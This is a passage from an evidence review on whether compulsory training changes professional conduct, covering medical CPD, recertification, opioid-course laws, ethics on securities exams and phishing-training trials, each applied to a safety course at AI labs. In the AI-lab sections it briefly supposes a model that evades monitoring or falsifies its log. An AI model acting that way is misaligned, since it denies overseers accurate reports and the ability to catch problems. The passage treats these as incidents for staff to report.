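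Other research also links poor compliance beforehand to larger gains. *The effectiveness of training strategies to improve healthcare provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2021) analysed 199 studies from 51 low- and middle-income countries. Group courses for professional health workers raised performance by a median of 7.3 points, or 5.1 points in the less biased studies. The average gain was 1.1 to 1.5 points larger for every 10 points lower that performance had been beforehand. This makes sense, since a clinic that already does the right thing 90 per cent of the time has only 10 points left to gain. However, the 2009 Cochrane edition found no such link in its smaller set of trials.

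The 2009 edition gives figures for complexity and importance. Two reviewers rated each behaviour's complexity by how many actions it involved, how much judgement it required, and whether one person could change it alone or the organisation had to change too. The median effect was −0.3 points for highly complex behaviours, 10.5 for moderately complex ones and 4.7 for simple ones. Outcomes of low importance, such as the total number of tests ordered, improved by 2.9 points, against 9.8 for moderate importance and 7.1 for high. The effect didn't rise or fall steadily with either complexity or importance, and all the figures come from 36 comparisons that the reviewers had trouble classifying. They are good evidence for pessimism about highly complex behaviours, but too weak to support finer distinctions.

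A training mandate would most directly affect attendance. Only 54 per cent of the trials in the 2009 edition had attendance of 80 per cent or more. Forsetlund and colleagues suggest that doctors may choose courses on subjects that interest them, where they already perform well, so those who stay away might have gained more than those who came. This is the best argument for compulsion in this literature, but it is a conjecture. High attendance may also just reflect a well-run clinic where any reform would have gone smoothly.

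Feedback has wider support than most items on the list. Johnson and May (2015), in *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare*, examined 67 reviews of ways to change clinical practice. Reviews of performance feedback, reminders and visits by a trained adviser tended to report better results. But Johnson and May were counting reviews that often included the same trials, and the evidence for reminders is mixed, since prompts after the course were associated with smaller gains in the 2021 Cochrane analysis.

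Effects were also larger when researchers measured them sooner after the training. Rowe and colleagues estimate that the benefit of a course on its own shrinks by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points a month and reaches zero after about 20 to 22 months. Their model showed no decline when supervisors followed up the training, but they consider an earlier analysis of the same collection of studies more reliable, and it did show a decline. An engineer who first encounters a reportable event a year after the course might have lost about half the benefit.

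### Lectures and workshops

In the 2021 analysis, courses that relied on lectures were associated with larger improvements than interactive courses, in which participants discuss cases, play roles or practise skills. This was surprising because most advice on medical education had favoured interactive teaching over lectures for two decades.

An early source of that advice was *Impact of formal continuing medical education* (1999), a review of 14 trials. Its authors could calculate effect sizes for only seven of them. Interactive and mixed sessions had an SMD of 0.67 (interval 0.01 to 1.45), and the authors concluded that lectures did not appear to change what doctors do. The trials are too few and the interval is too wide to settle the matter.

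Main and Anderson's 2023 review for regulators, *Evidence for continuing professional development standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, still gives this advice. It covered 37 studies and concluded that training works best when it is interactive, varied and repeated. It bases its claim that lectures alone do very little on three overviews of earlier reviews, and the table illustrating this claim is adapted from a 2005 overview whose sources date from 1984 to 2004. The newer and older reviews therefore agree partly because they draw on the same evidence.

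The 2009 Cochrane edition doesn't clearly support either side. Mixed courses had the largest median gain, at 13.6 points, followed by lectures at 6.9 and purely interactive courses at 3.0. However, the mixed group included courses that were described too vaguely to classify. The reviewers suggested combining mixed and interactive courses into one category in future, and with the two combined, some interaction still seemed to help. Workshops may also have aimed at behaviour that is harder to change, such as how doctors talk to patients, while lectures covered simple prescribing rules.

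Only trials that teach the same material through both lectures and interactive sessions can separate the effect of the teaching method from that of the task. In one such trial, on drugs for acute diarrhoea in Indonesia, prescribers in the interactive group improved by 1.4 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2021 Cochrane review had only three such studies with yes-or-no measures of practice, covering 370 health workers, and one that used a scale. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low and drew no conclusion. Rowe and colleagues found that lectures outperformed interactive sessions by a median of 5 points in direct comparisons in poorer countries, but their wider statistical model showed no clear difference.

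The dispute is unresolved, as is a similar one about engagement in safety courses for manual workers. Where training happens and whether it includes practice on real cases may matter more than whether people talk during the session. Rowe and colleagues found that average gains were 6 to 10 points larger when at least some training took place where people worked, and about 7 points larger when it included work with patients. These findings are also associations. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be a session at the engineer's own desk, with real logs.

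### What the pattern predicts for AI labs

Reporting an incident has most of the favourable features. One engineer can file a report alone, and doing so is simple, though recognising an incident may take some judgement. The course would aim to increase reporting, which is probably infrequent at companies where the rules are new, so there is room to improve. Staff can see why a model that evades monitoring matters, and the company can give them feedback by telling them what happened to their reports.

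Holding back a release has one of these features, an important outcome. Trainers would be asking people to do less of something their company exists to do. The senior staff who decide have uncertain evidence, and a different decision may require changes to budgets, launch plans and promises to customers. Holding back a release is therefore a highly complex behaviour by the 2009 reviewers' definition, and courses achieved nothing for behaviours in that group. Feedback is also poor, since a company that delays a model rarely learns what would have happened otherwise.

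Written rules could narrow the gap. In one study that Rowe and colleagues cite, health workers who learned to apply a fixed protocol to screening results improved by 8.4 points more than those who learned to use their own judgement. At an AI lab, a release rule with a clear threshold would be easier to teach than general caution, but the people in charge would have to agree to obey it.

Trials on reporting drug reactions give more direct evidence about incident reporting. Based only on the general evidence from medical courses, the best guess is that a decent course would raise reporting by several percentage points, perhaps by more than ten where hardly anyone reports now, and leave release decisions mostly unchanged.

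## What happened when professions made continuing education compulsory

The trials in teaching and medicine compare people who took a course with people who didn't. A training mandate is harder to judge, because many of the people it covers were already taking courses. It mainly affects the rest, who now attend because they have to.

Reluctant participants might gain more than volunteers, as the Cochrane reviewers suspected, but they might also look for the shortest course that counts and answer email throughout.

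A mandate also changes which courses providers offer. Providers gain thousands of customers who need credits by a deadline, and cheap, easy courses will sell well to them. American states' rules for doctors support participation but don't ensure that the courses are good, according to *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, a survey of endocrinologists. Drug companies and other suppliers sponsor some courses, and Main and Anderson note that optometry is the only Australian health profession to limit how much sponsored training counts toward the requirement.

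Mandates raise attendance. Main and Anderson cite surveys in which psychologists without a mandate completed a third fewer credits than those with one, and physiotherapists without a mandate completed 16 per cent fewer. In a survey of 5,198 North American psychologists, 64.3 per cent of those who had to study ethics had taken an ethics course in the past year, compared with 40.7 per cent of those who did not have to.

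That gap of 24 points also suggests that a mandate might achieve little even if the courses work. Suppose an ethics course raises good conduct by 4 percentage points among those who take it, the median gain in the Cochrane review. If the mandate brings in an extra 24 people in every hundred, conduct across the profession improves by about 1 point. Hardly any study of a mandate could detect that, so a null result doesn't prove the courses are useless. This problem would mostly disappear at an AI lab with no previous safety course, since the mandate would bring in nearly everyone.

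### The four studies in the Australian review

Main and Anderson concluded in 2023 that compulsory continuing professional development (CPD) strongly motivates health workers to complete it and improves their knowledge and behaviour. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency, one of the two institutions behind their review, is part of a national scheme that makes CPD compulsory in 16 health professions, and the review was meant to inform new versions of the scheme's CPD rules. The agency's involvement is no reason to dismiss the review, but the claim about behaviour needs checking against the four studies that Main and Anderson found on compulsion.

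| Who | Comparison | Result | Main and Anderson's quality grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dental hygienists | 764 in states that require infection-control courses, 998 in other states | Better self-reported compliance under the mandate | Low |
| Ontario doctors | 942 with a public complaint against them, 1,850 without | Fewer quality-of-care complaints among doctors who reported doing CPD | High |
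| Illinois psychologists | Complaint rates before and after a mandate | No change | Medium |
| Illinois psychologists | 790 psychologists' own ratings as the mandate came in | More perceived learning and effectiveness | Low |

Only the study of hygienists, by Kelsch and colleagues, found better practice under a mandate than without one. According to *Effects of mandatory continuing education related to infection control* (2018), a summary by the disinfectant company Virox, 29 per cent of the hygienists surveyed answered an 18-question online survey, in which they rated their own compliance with eight practices. Kelsch and colleagues warned that people keen on infection control may have been likelier to answer, and that some may have described better habits than an observer would see. A compulsory course could make such overstatement more common, because someone who has just learned the correct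 procedure knows which answer to give. States that require these courses may also inspect dental surgeries more strictly, which could explain some of the difference.

The Ontario study is better, but it doesn't test a mandate. Wenghofer and colleagues compared the CPD reported by doctors who received complaints in 2008 and 2009 with that reported by doctors who received none, using reports for the year before. The odds of a quality-of-care complaint (the number of doctors with one divided by the number without) were about 40 per cent lower among doctors who reported CPD. Those doctors may be more conscientious. A doctor who keeps up with courses and records them probably also keeps good notes and returns patients' calls, and forcing other doctors to attend courses would not give them those habits.

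In Illinois, Rothke and colleagues came closest to testing the rule itself. They found that the average rate of complaints to the state regulator per licensed psychologist was almost identical in 2009 to 2014 and 2015 to 2018. The number of approved course providers grew substantially over the same years, so the mandate, or something that coincided with it, created a market for courses.

The Illinois result is still weak evidence that the mandate failed. The state phased the rule in between 2012 and 2015, so the "before" period includes years when it partly applied. The study had no comparison state, so a national rise in complaints could have hidden a benefit. Complaints are also a crude measure, since most mediocre therapy never leads to one.

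The fourth study, *Exploring the Impact of Continuing Education Mandates* (Neimeyer, Taylor and colleagues, 2019), covers nearly ten years of the same change. It tracked how much continuing education Illinois psychologists took and what they thought it did for them. Participation rose, as did psychologists' ratings of their own learning and effectiveness, but the complaint rate did not change. A company that surveyed its engineers after a compulsory safety course could easily see the same pattern and mistake the ratings for evidence that the course had worked.

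Main and Anderson reached their conclusion mostly by inference. They argue that because mandates raise participation and CPD in general improves behaviour, making CPD compulsory has many benefits. The effect on participation is well supported, but the evidence that CPD improves behaviour comes largely from courses that people chose or that researchers designed with care, and it may not hold for reluctant people on the cheapest course available. On the direct question of whether some CPD should be compulsory, Main and Anderson offer only the hygienists' survey, which they graded as low quality.

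Their search covered only work from 2015 onward, so it missed a much larger study of psychologists. Neimeyer, Taylor and Orwig (2013) compared disciplinary action against 92,478 psychologists in places with a general mandate, a specific ethics mandate or no mandate. Neither the existence of a mandate nor the number of credits it required was associated with the rate of disciplinary action. Places with more misconduct may have been quicker to adopt mandates, which would hide a benefit. Regulators also discipline only a few psychologists, often for conduct that a seminar would not have prevented. Even so, if compulsory ethics courses greatly reduced serious misconduct, a comparison of this size should have shown some sign of it.

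### Doctors who had to recertify and doctors who were exempt

American medicine has had several natural experiments, in which a change affects some people and not others for reasons unconnected with how they behave. They arose because states set their own CPD rules and because the American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists in adult medicine, changed its requirements for some doctors but not others.

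State requirements ranged from nothing to 50 hours of continuing education a year, and between 2006 and 2013 five states introduced a requirement or raised the yearly hours. Vandergrift, Gray and Weng (2015) compared internists' scores on the board exam they take every ten years before and after these changes, using states with stable rules to account for national trends. They also adjusted for each doctor's score on the original certification exam.

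Doctors' scores rose by 12.4 points in states that raised the required hours. That is a standardized mean difference of 0.13, which would move an average doctor from the 50th to the 55th percentile (the 54th in the later journal version). Scores did not clearly change in the three states that shortened the period for completing the hours.

This is the best evidence that a mandate can teach people something, but it isn't conclusive. Only about 5 per cent of the 21,314 doctors worked in states that raised the required hours. With so few states, another local change could have produced part of the gain, although the researchers found that no single state accounted for it. The study also came from the board that runs the exam, and it measured knowledge, which was a poor guide to whether pupils benefited in the mathematics and science trials.

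A change in the board's own rule allows a better comparison. The board certified doctors for life until 1990, when it began to issue ten-year certificates, after which a doctor had to complete a programme called Maintenance of Certification (MOC). Doctors who had certified in 1989 were permanently exempt, while those who certified in 1991 had to complete MOC by 2001. The two groups were close in age and had trained at nearly the same time, and few can have planned their careers around the rule.

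*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared 956 internists from the 1991 group, who had to recertify, with 974 from the 1989 group, who did not. It used the records of about 154,000 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, to count hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. These rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per thousand patients a year among patients of the 1991 group, and from 37.0 to 61.4 among patients of the 1989 group. After adjustment, the two increases differed by 0.1 per thousand (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9).

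That interval rules out a change of more than about 3 per cent in either direction, so compulsory recertification almost certainly did not prevent many admissions. One of the researchers said in *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014) that the results "neither rule out nor support" an effect on quality. This is too cautious about admissions but fair about other aspects of quality, since a doctor could diagnose better or prescribe more carefully without changing how many patients are admitted.

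Annual costs per patient grew by $167 less (confidence interval $64 to $271) for patients whose doctors had to recertify, about 2.5 per cent of the average cost. These doctors may have ordered fewer pointless tests, but the study did not measure waste directly, and it is unclear whether their patients were better off.

A second study in the same issue of *JAMA* looked at what doctors did. *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, by Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, compared 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 whose certificates did not expire, at four hospitals for military veterans. It found no significant difference between the groups on any of ten measures of care, such as control of blood pressure and the use of aspirin after a heart attack.

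With only 34 exempt doctors, some of the confidence intervals were wide enough to include a large effect. For one group of heart drugs, the odds of correct treatment could have been anywhere from 43 per cent lower to 90 per cent higher. Age may also have affected the comparison, because doctors with lifetime certificates had qualified earlier. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for years since certification, but the year of certification also determined who was exempt, so no adjustment can fully separate the effects of the two. The Medicare study mostly avoids this problem by comparing doctors who certified two years apart.

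Later work that the board funded is more favourable to MOC. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* found that doctors who had kept up their certification met the standard for breast screening more often than doctors who had let it lapse, by 4.6 percentage points after adjustment, and the standard for cholesterol tests in heart patients by 1.7 points. Their lead on eye examinations was not statistically significant. The paper acknowledges that the two groups may have differed in other ways, a weakness it shares with the study of complaints in Ontario.

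*Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, a sceptical commentary, cites a count of 33 studies, of which 16 linked maintenance of certification with better outcomes, 14 found no association and three found worse outcomes. Such a count gives a small survey as much weight as the Medicare study. Comparisons are more trustworthy when a rule determined who recertified, rather than the doctor's own choice, and neither of the two such comparisons from 2014 found better care.

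### Compulsory courses on opioids

American states also made doctors take courses on prescribing opioid painkillers as overdose deaths climbed. The effect of the courses is very hard to isolate because states passed so many other measures at around the same time.

In 2012 Kentucky tightened its rules on prescribing controlled drugs and, in the same law, required continuing training on opioids. Chahal and Northrip (2019) report in *Tackling the Opioid Epidemic* that one training provider, where they both worked, had trained 8,893 people by 2017. More than 6,000 participants committed to some change in practice, and prescriptions for a drug that treats opioid addiction rose. Chahal and Northrip attribute the rise to those commitments, but the new prescribing rules could have caused it just as easily.

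Other laws probably account for much of the change in prescribing nationally. The share of first opioid prescriptions that lasted more than a week fell from 23.8 per cent in 2007 to 14.9 per cent in 2018, according to *The effect of state policies on rates of high-risk prescribing*. The fall was associated with limits on duration and with rules that made doctors check a patient's record in a shared database. Researchers who study courses without accounting for such laws could attribute the laws' effects to the teaching.

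*U.S. state policies on opioid prescribing* (2022) sorted the contents of each state's policies into six kinds of provision and looked at whether opioid deaths grew more slowly in the two years after a state adopted each kind. Strong provisions on prescriber training were the only kind followed by slower growth in deaths from both prescription and non-prescription opioids.

There are two reasons to doubt that this result shows compulsory training works. First, a provision counted as strong if it said that doctors "should" take training, so the group includes recommendations as well as mandates. Second, a prescribing course teaches little that would directly prevent deaths from street drugs such as heroin. If those deaths also slowed within two years, the states were probably doing other things that helped.

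Some states also required clinicians who prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, to complete more training than federal rules then required. *Association of Selected State Policies and Requirements for Buprenorphine Treatment* found that treatment increased, although the extra requirement could have deterred clinicians. By the fourth year, there were more than ten additional patient-months of treatment per thousand residents. In a county of 200,000 people, that would mean about 333 more patients if each stayed in treatment for six months.

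The paper's explanation is that many clinicians avoid prescribing the drug because they don't feel they know enough, and the extra course gives them confidence. States that added the requirement may also have been spending more on treatment, so the course may not be the only cause. If the explanation is right, it is relevant to incident reports, since an engineer may keep quiet about a strange log because she isn't sure it counts as an incident.

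Compulsion can also change behaviour before any teaching takes place. Medical regulators in Canada referred some doctors to an opioid-prescribing course at the University of Toronto. Compared with similar doctors, those doctors cut their prescribing sharply in the year before the course, and the course had no further effect over the next two years. They were presumably responding to the regulators' attention. Comparing their prescribing a year before the course with a year after it would have made the course look very effective.

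### Ethics questions in a securities exam

The strongest evidence that compulsory teaching can improve conduct comes from American finance. People who want to sell investment advice must first pass a standard exam such as the Series 66. Until 2010, 80 per cent of its questions covered rules and ethics, and the rest were technical questions on investments and markets. From 2010 the split was 50–50, so new candidates had less reason to study ethics.

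*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. The data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives between 2007 and 2017, according to MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019). Advisers whose version had more ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct, and the pattern was similar for fraud, theft and deception. Advisers might break a disclosure rule because they never learned it, but they don't forge signatures out of ignorance, so the exam seems to have affected more than their knowledge of the rules.

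The design deals with several of the problems in the studies of doctors and psychologists. Everyone had to take the exam, so the results don't reflect differences between people who were keen to take it and people who were reluctant. Comparing colleagues at the same employer also removes differences between honest and dishonest firms. The remaining problem is that everyone who took the older exam passed it earlier. The researchers controlled for experience, but people who entered the business before 2010 may have differed from later entrants in ways that no control captures.

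The exam's pass mark also changed at the same time. Pass the Test (2009), an exam-preparation company, told customers that it would rise from 71 to 75 per cent in January 2010. This probably doesn't explain the result, because a higher pass mark should have kept out more of the careless candidates, but the later group had more misconduct.

Sutherland (2020) reports in *Study finds ethics can be taught* that the ethics material made the most difference to the least experienced advisers and little or none to those who already had misconduct on their records. The material also made less difference at firms where misconduct was common. Sutherland suggests that early exposure prepares people to behave well later.

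Advisers who had passed the older exam were more likely to leave an employer in trouble. At Wells Fargo, which had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, they were the most likely to leave after the scandal broke in 2016. Across the industry, such departures also predicted scandals at the firm the following year.

The study compares two versions of a compulsory exam, so it shows that the content of a requirement matters but not whether having one is better than having none. Candidates who failed the exam couldn't give advice, whereas employers' compulsory security courses rarely keep anyone from working. The closest equivalent at an AI lab would be a test that new engineers had to pass before they could work on frontier models. The finding is less encouraging for release decisions, because senior people whose habits are already set make most of them. Engineers who learn to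 recognise a serious problem might also resign over it instead of reporting it, which would leave the lab with fewer people inclined to object.

Researchers may soon be able to test a yearly mandate directly in the same industry. In late 2020 the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), the body for state regulators that designs the Series 66, published a model rule requiring investment adviser representatives to take annual courses, including credits in ethics. Each state decides whether and when to adopt it, and InvestmentNews' *IARs in 10 states, D.C. must complete continuing education by year-end* lists ten where it took effect on the same January 1. NASAA's *IAR CE FAQs as of June 2026* (2026) explains that people who register for the first time in one of these states need not take courses until the following January. Researchers could therefore compare misconduct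 records across states that adopted the rule at different times, using the same public database that Kowaleski and colleagues used.

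## Compulsory security training for office staff

The yearly online cybersecurity course is probably the closest existing match to a compulsory safety module at an AI company. American health privacy rules require hospitals to train their staff in security, and payment-card standards and insurers push other employers to do the same. Many employers also regularly test their staff with fake attacks, so researchers can observe what people do after the course instead of relying on surveys or complaint rates.

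Most of these tests concern phishing, in which a fraudster posing as a colleague, a supplier or the IT department sends an email to get the recipient to click a link, type in a password or open an infected file. In a phishing simulation, the employer sends a harmless imitation, and software records who clicks and often who reports the email. Staff usually know that such tests happen, but not when. Anyone who clicks may land on a page that reveals the test and explains the warning signs, which is known as embedded training.

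Most research on training measures how many staff click on phishing links, which somewhat overstates the danger. *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) found that click rates at a German university hospital were 9 to 23 percentage points higher than the share of staff who went on to use the fake login form.

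### The yearly course

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a test at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. During eight months of 2023, the hospital system sent more than 19,500 staff one fake phishing email a month, using ten different emails in total. All staff also had to take a yearly course of videos and quizzes, much of it about phishing. Each person had to retake the course 365 days after last finishing it, so on any test day some staff had just taken it and others had taken it eleven months earlier.

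People who had just finished the course were no less likely to click than people who had finished it earlier, so the course does not seem to have helped for a few months and then worn off. Each extra 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of a click by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), so the odds stayed flat or fell very slightly. About one in six employees were overdue for the course, and they did no worse than people who had finished it within the past month.

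This result is only a correlation with timing. The hospital had no group that skipped the course, and a benefit that never faded would have produced the same flat line. The hospital's records can't rule out such a benefit, but it is unlikely, since earlier research that Ho and colleagues cite found that scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level within about five months, or even one.

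Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned staff at an American financial technology firm to a compulsory video course with a quiz, the same videos followed by interactive exercises, or no course until the study was over. Each person then received one fake phishing email within three months. The table combines the two trained groups, and its intervals are rough calculations from the published percentages.

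| | No course (462 staff) | Either course (12,049 staff) | Risk difference (points) | Approximate 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the link | 9.8% | 10.5% | 0.7 | −2.1 to 3.5 |
| Reported the email | 8.9% | 9.7% | 0.8 | −1.9 to 3.4 |

Few other experiments test a training mandate this directly. The second row is the more relevant one for AI labs. Both courses taught staff how to use the reporting button, so the researchers measured exactly what the trainers had taught. The untrained group was small because the firm needed most staff trained for compliance, so the interval is wide enough to include a gain of up to 3.4 points, more than a third of the starting rate. It just excludes the 4-point median gain that the Cochrane reviewers found for medical courses.

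The courses may have helped more with difficult emails than with easy ones. Trained staff's click rate, relative to untrained staff's, was 9 to 10 percentage points lower on the hardest emails than on the easy ones, partly because trained staff clicked on easy emails more often than untrained staff did. This could well be chance, because the 462 untrained people were spread across three levels of difficulty.

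In an earlier poster from the same project, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis found that interactive training raised the reporting of phishing emails by 37 per cent compared with no training. The sample was about 4,000, according to the abstract. In the full data, the interactive group reported 9.9 per cent of emails and the untrained group 8.9 per cent, a relative gain of 11 per cent that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A company that ran a small pilot of a safety course and stopped at the first good result could easily overestimate the course's effect in the same way.

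### Training after a mistaken click

The San Diego study also included an experiment on embedded training, in which the hospital randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950. People in four of the groups saw a training page whenever they clicked on a fake email. The page was either general or tailored to the email they had fallen for, and either plain text or an interactive series of questions. People in the fifth group saw only an error message.

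| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

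On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. After adjustment for the type of email and other differences, their odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower (confidence interval 5 to 14 per cent). Training had a small effect, and the choice of email mattered far more. Nearly a third of staff clicked on the email with news about vacation policy, whether or not they had been trained.

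The 1.7 points understate the page's effect on people who saw it, because only those who clicked got any training. About 10 per cent of staff had clicked on at least one email after the first month, and 56 per cent after the eighth. If that share rose steadily, around 30 per cent of the trained groups had seen a training page at a typical point in the study. If the page had no effect on anyone else, seeing it made people perhaps 5 or 6 points less likely to click. A compulsory course would avoid this dilution because everyone would take it.

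Even the people who reached the training page mostly ignored it. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and between 37 and 51 per cent, depending on the type of page, lasted no measurable time, though software that blocks scripts may account for some of those. Staff completed only 24 per cent of sessions. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason, since people finished 23 per cent of first sessions and 24 per cent of repeat sessions. In one earlier laboratory study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material, which may help explain why laboratory results for this kind of training look much better.

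People who finished the interactive training had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who were given it but didn't finish. That may be because careful people are both likelier to finish a course and less likely to click. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished the plain-text training did no better than those who abandoned it. But people who finished the interactive training were probably more conscientious than those who finished the plain-text version, which weakens this argument. The interactive training required them to answer every question, and fewer people finished it, while finishing the plain page took little more than scrolling down and pressing a button.

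### Larger and stricter versions

The San Diego result is more favourable to training than an earlier one from Europe. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each eight fake emails. Half of the staff, chosen at random, were shown a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half clicked on about 6.1 per cent of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with about 5.2 per cent (3,087 clicks) for the other half.

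The increase is surprising, because nobody had to read the page. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave staff a false sense of security. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people answered the questionnaire in full, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

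Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, studied 4,554 employees and found that making the most susceptible staff do phishing training brought no significant improvement. Embedded training, which is shown to people when they fall for a simulated phishing email, did reduce clicks. But a short message that taught nothing and only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well. They concluded that the benefit comes from the reminder, and that people fall for phishing because they aren't paying attention at that moment, rather than because they don't know what it is. Rewards for reporting fake emails made no difference. The study lasted only six weeks, so it can't show whether reminders keep working.

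### Why a falling click rate can mislead

The strongest apparent evidence for compulsory training comes from 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (*Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, 2025) tracked about 1,300 employees who received more than 13,000 fake emails during 2024. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate dropped from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter, and the researchers credit the training with halving it within about six months.

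The study had no untrained control group. The researchers randomly divided staff into 30 groups, but the same training rule applied to everyone, so the only comparison is between earlier and later months. That comparison is fair only if the emails stayed equally convincing. Failure rates for the 31 emails ranged from 0 to 36 per cent. For example, 10.8 per cent of recipients fell for a message about updating personal details, while 2.9 per cent fell for an unusual sign-in alert. A change in the mix of emails could produce a 4-point drop by itself.

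On the San Diego figures, if a company sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook password email in June, its failure rate would fall from about 31 per cent to 2 per cent without any training. Comparing trained staff with an untrained group that receives the same emails in the same months corrects for this. An easier email lowers the failure rate in both groups, so the remaining gap between them is the effect of the training.

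Staffing also changed during the year in the Tóth study. Failures were lowest in August, when most staff were on holiday, and rose in periods when new employees arrived. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce in those periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

Tóth and colleagues also say that employees who failed a test and took the course were 70 per cent less likely to repeat the mistake. But they report that about 70 per cent of people who fell for one email did not fall for another, which is a different claim. People received up to ten emails each, and 5.1 per cent of all emails succeeded. An untrained person with that chance of falling for each email would avoid falling for any of five more emails 77 per cent of the time, and any of nine more 62 per cent of the time. People who have fallen for one email are probably more gullible than average, so the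 courses may have done some good, but the 70 per cent figure isn't evidence that they did.

A related problem is that embedded training reaches only people who have already clicked on a fake email. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, March 2026) examined this using records of 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 staff at an American university. People who had clicked on one fake email and seen the training page clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not clicked.

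Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as how busy or how trusting they are. Hydari and colleagues estimate that the click and its training page together raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The lower figure comes from a model that allows for these differences, and the higher one from a model that also corrects for the way past clicks determine who gets trained. A third common method gave a fall of 8.8 points, which they reject as a known statistical artefact in data with few observations per person. A randomised control group is very useful when reasonable-looking methods give opposite directions for an effect.

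The study's explanation for the increase is that clicking led only to a friendly web page, so people learned that it was harmless. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who dismissed it within ten. The increase almost disappeared when the page explained the emotion or mental shortcut the email had exploited and told people how to report the email. But the university didn't assign the page designs at random, and the study compares people who clicked with people who didn't, not trained clickers with untrained ones. It therefore gives some reason to doubt bland training pages but can't show that they are worse than no page.

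### From suspicious emails to strange logs

AI lab staff are likely to be inattentive too, and requiring them to finish the training may not change that. Staff in San Diego and at the financial technology firm had to finish their courses, and the requirement had no visible effect on what they did. Lain and colleagues caution that their 2021 findings may not apply to software companies with very specialised staff, but there is no evidence in these studies that technical people read compulsory web pages more patiently than others.

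The results on clicking phishing links carry over poorly to AI safety training, because avoiding a trick is unlike reporting a known problem. A phishing email is written to escape notice, and a moment's lapse is enough for it to work. An engineer who finds that a model has falsified its log has already noticed the problem and has time to think. A course could still help her if she doesn't know the reporting rules. Most office workers already knew what phishing was before training, so a course had less to teach them.

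One mistaken click can also compromise a whole company. Tolsdorf and colleagues calculate that after 69 emails are delivered, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one hospital employee will use the fake login form. Lowering each person's risk by a percentage point or two barely changes that. But a single report can alert the company, and Lain and colleagues estimated in 2021 that if an attack reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, probably one of them within five minutes. A modest rise in individual reporting could therefore be useful at an AI lab if several people see the same log, though much less so if only one does.

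The reporting results are the closest match to the AI lab case, and they are discouraging. Reporting a suspicious email takes one click and doesn't embarrass a colleague or delay a launch. Yet fewer than one in ten untrained staff at the financial technology firm did it, and the courses raised that rate by less than a percentage point. However, many employees may have recognised the fake email and deleted it because that was enough to keep them safe, whereas ignoring a falsified log leaves the problem in place.

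People are also slow to report their own mistakes. In the 2021 study, only 6 per cent of untrained employees who fell for a fake email reported it straight afterwards. Most of the others had presumably not realised it was fake, but some may have been ashamed. Of 530 hospital employees who fell for a test email and answered a survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, 60 per cent said it had left them at least moderately scared and 41 per cent felt shame. An AI company that planted harmless incidents to see whether staff reported them would have to take care not to cause similar fear and shame.

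Feedback may help sustain reporting. Employees in the 2021 study kept using the reporting button for all 15 months, and those who were told they had caught a malicious email went on to report more. However, Lain and colleagues grouped people partly by what they had reported, so anyone who had flagged only legitimate emails counted as having had no positive feedback. The comparison was therefore only partly randomized, and those people may have been less skilled or less interested to begin with.

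Changes to the email system worked much better than teaching. In the 2021 study, a short warning at the top of a suspicious email cut clicks by about two thirds, and a longer warning with reasons did no better. At the German hospital, warning banners and spam filtering reduced risky logins by 81 to 94 per cent. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports the researchers' advice to focus on two-factor authentication and on password managers that work only on the correct website. The researchers already knew which emails in the warning tests were fake, so a real filter, which misses some attacks, would do less well. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be monitoring software that flags a suspicious log and opens a draft incident report. It would reach the engineer when she needs it, instead of months earlier, but it could flag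 only the kinds of incident its designers had anticipated.

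## Safety training in hazardous workplaces and airline cockpits

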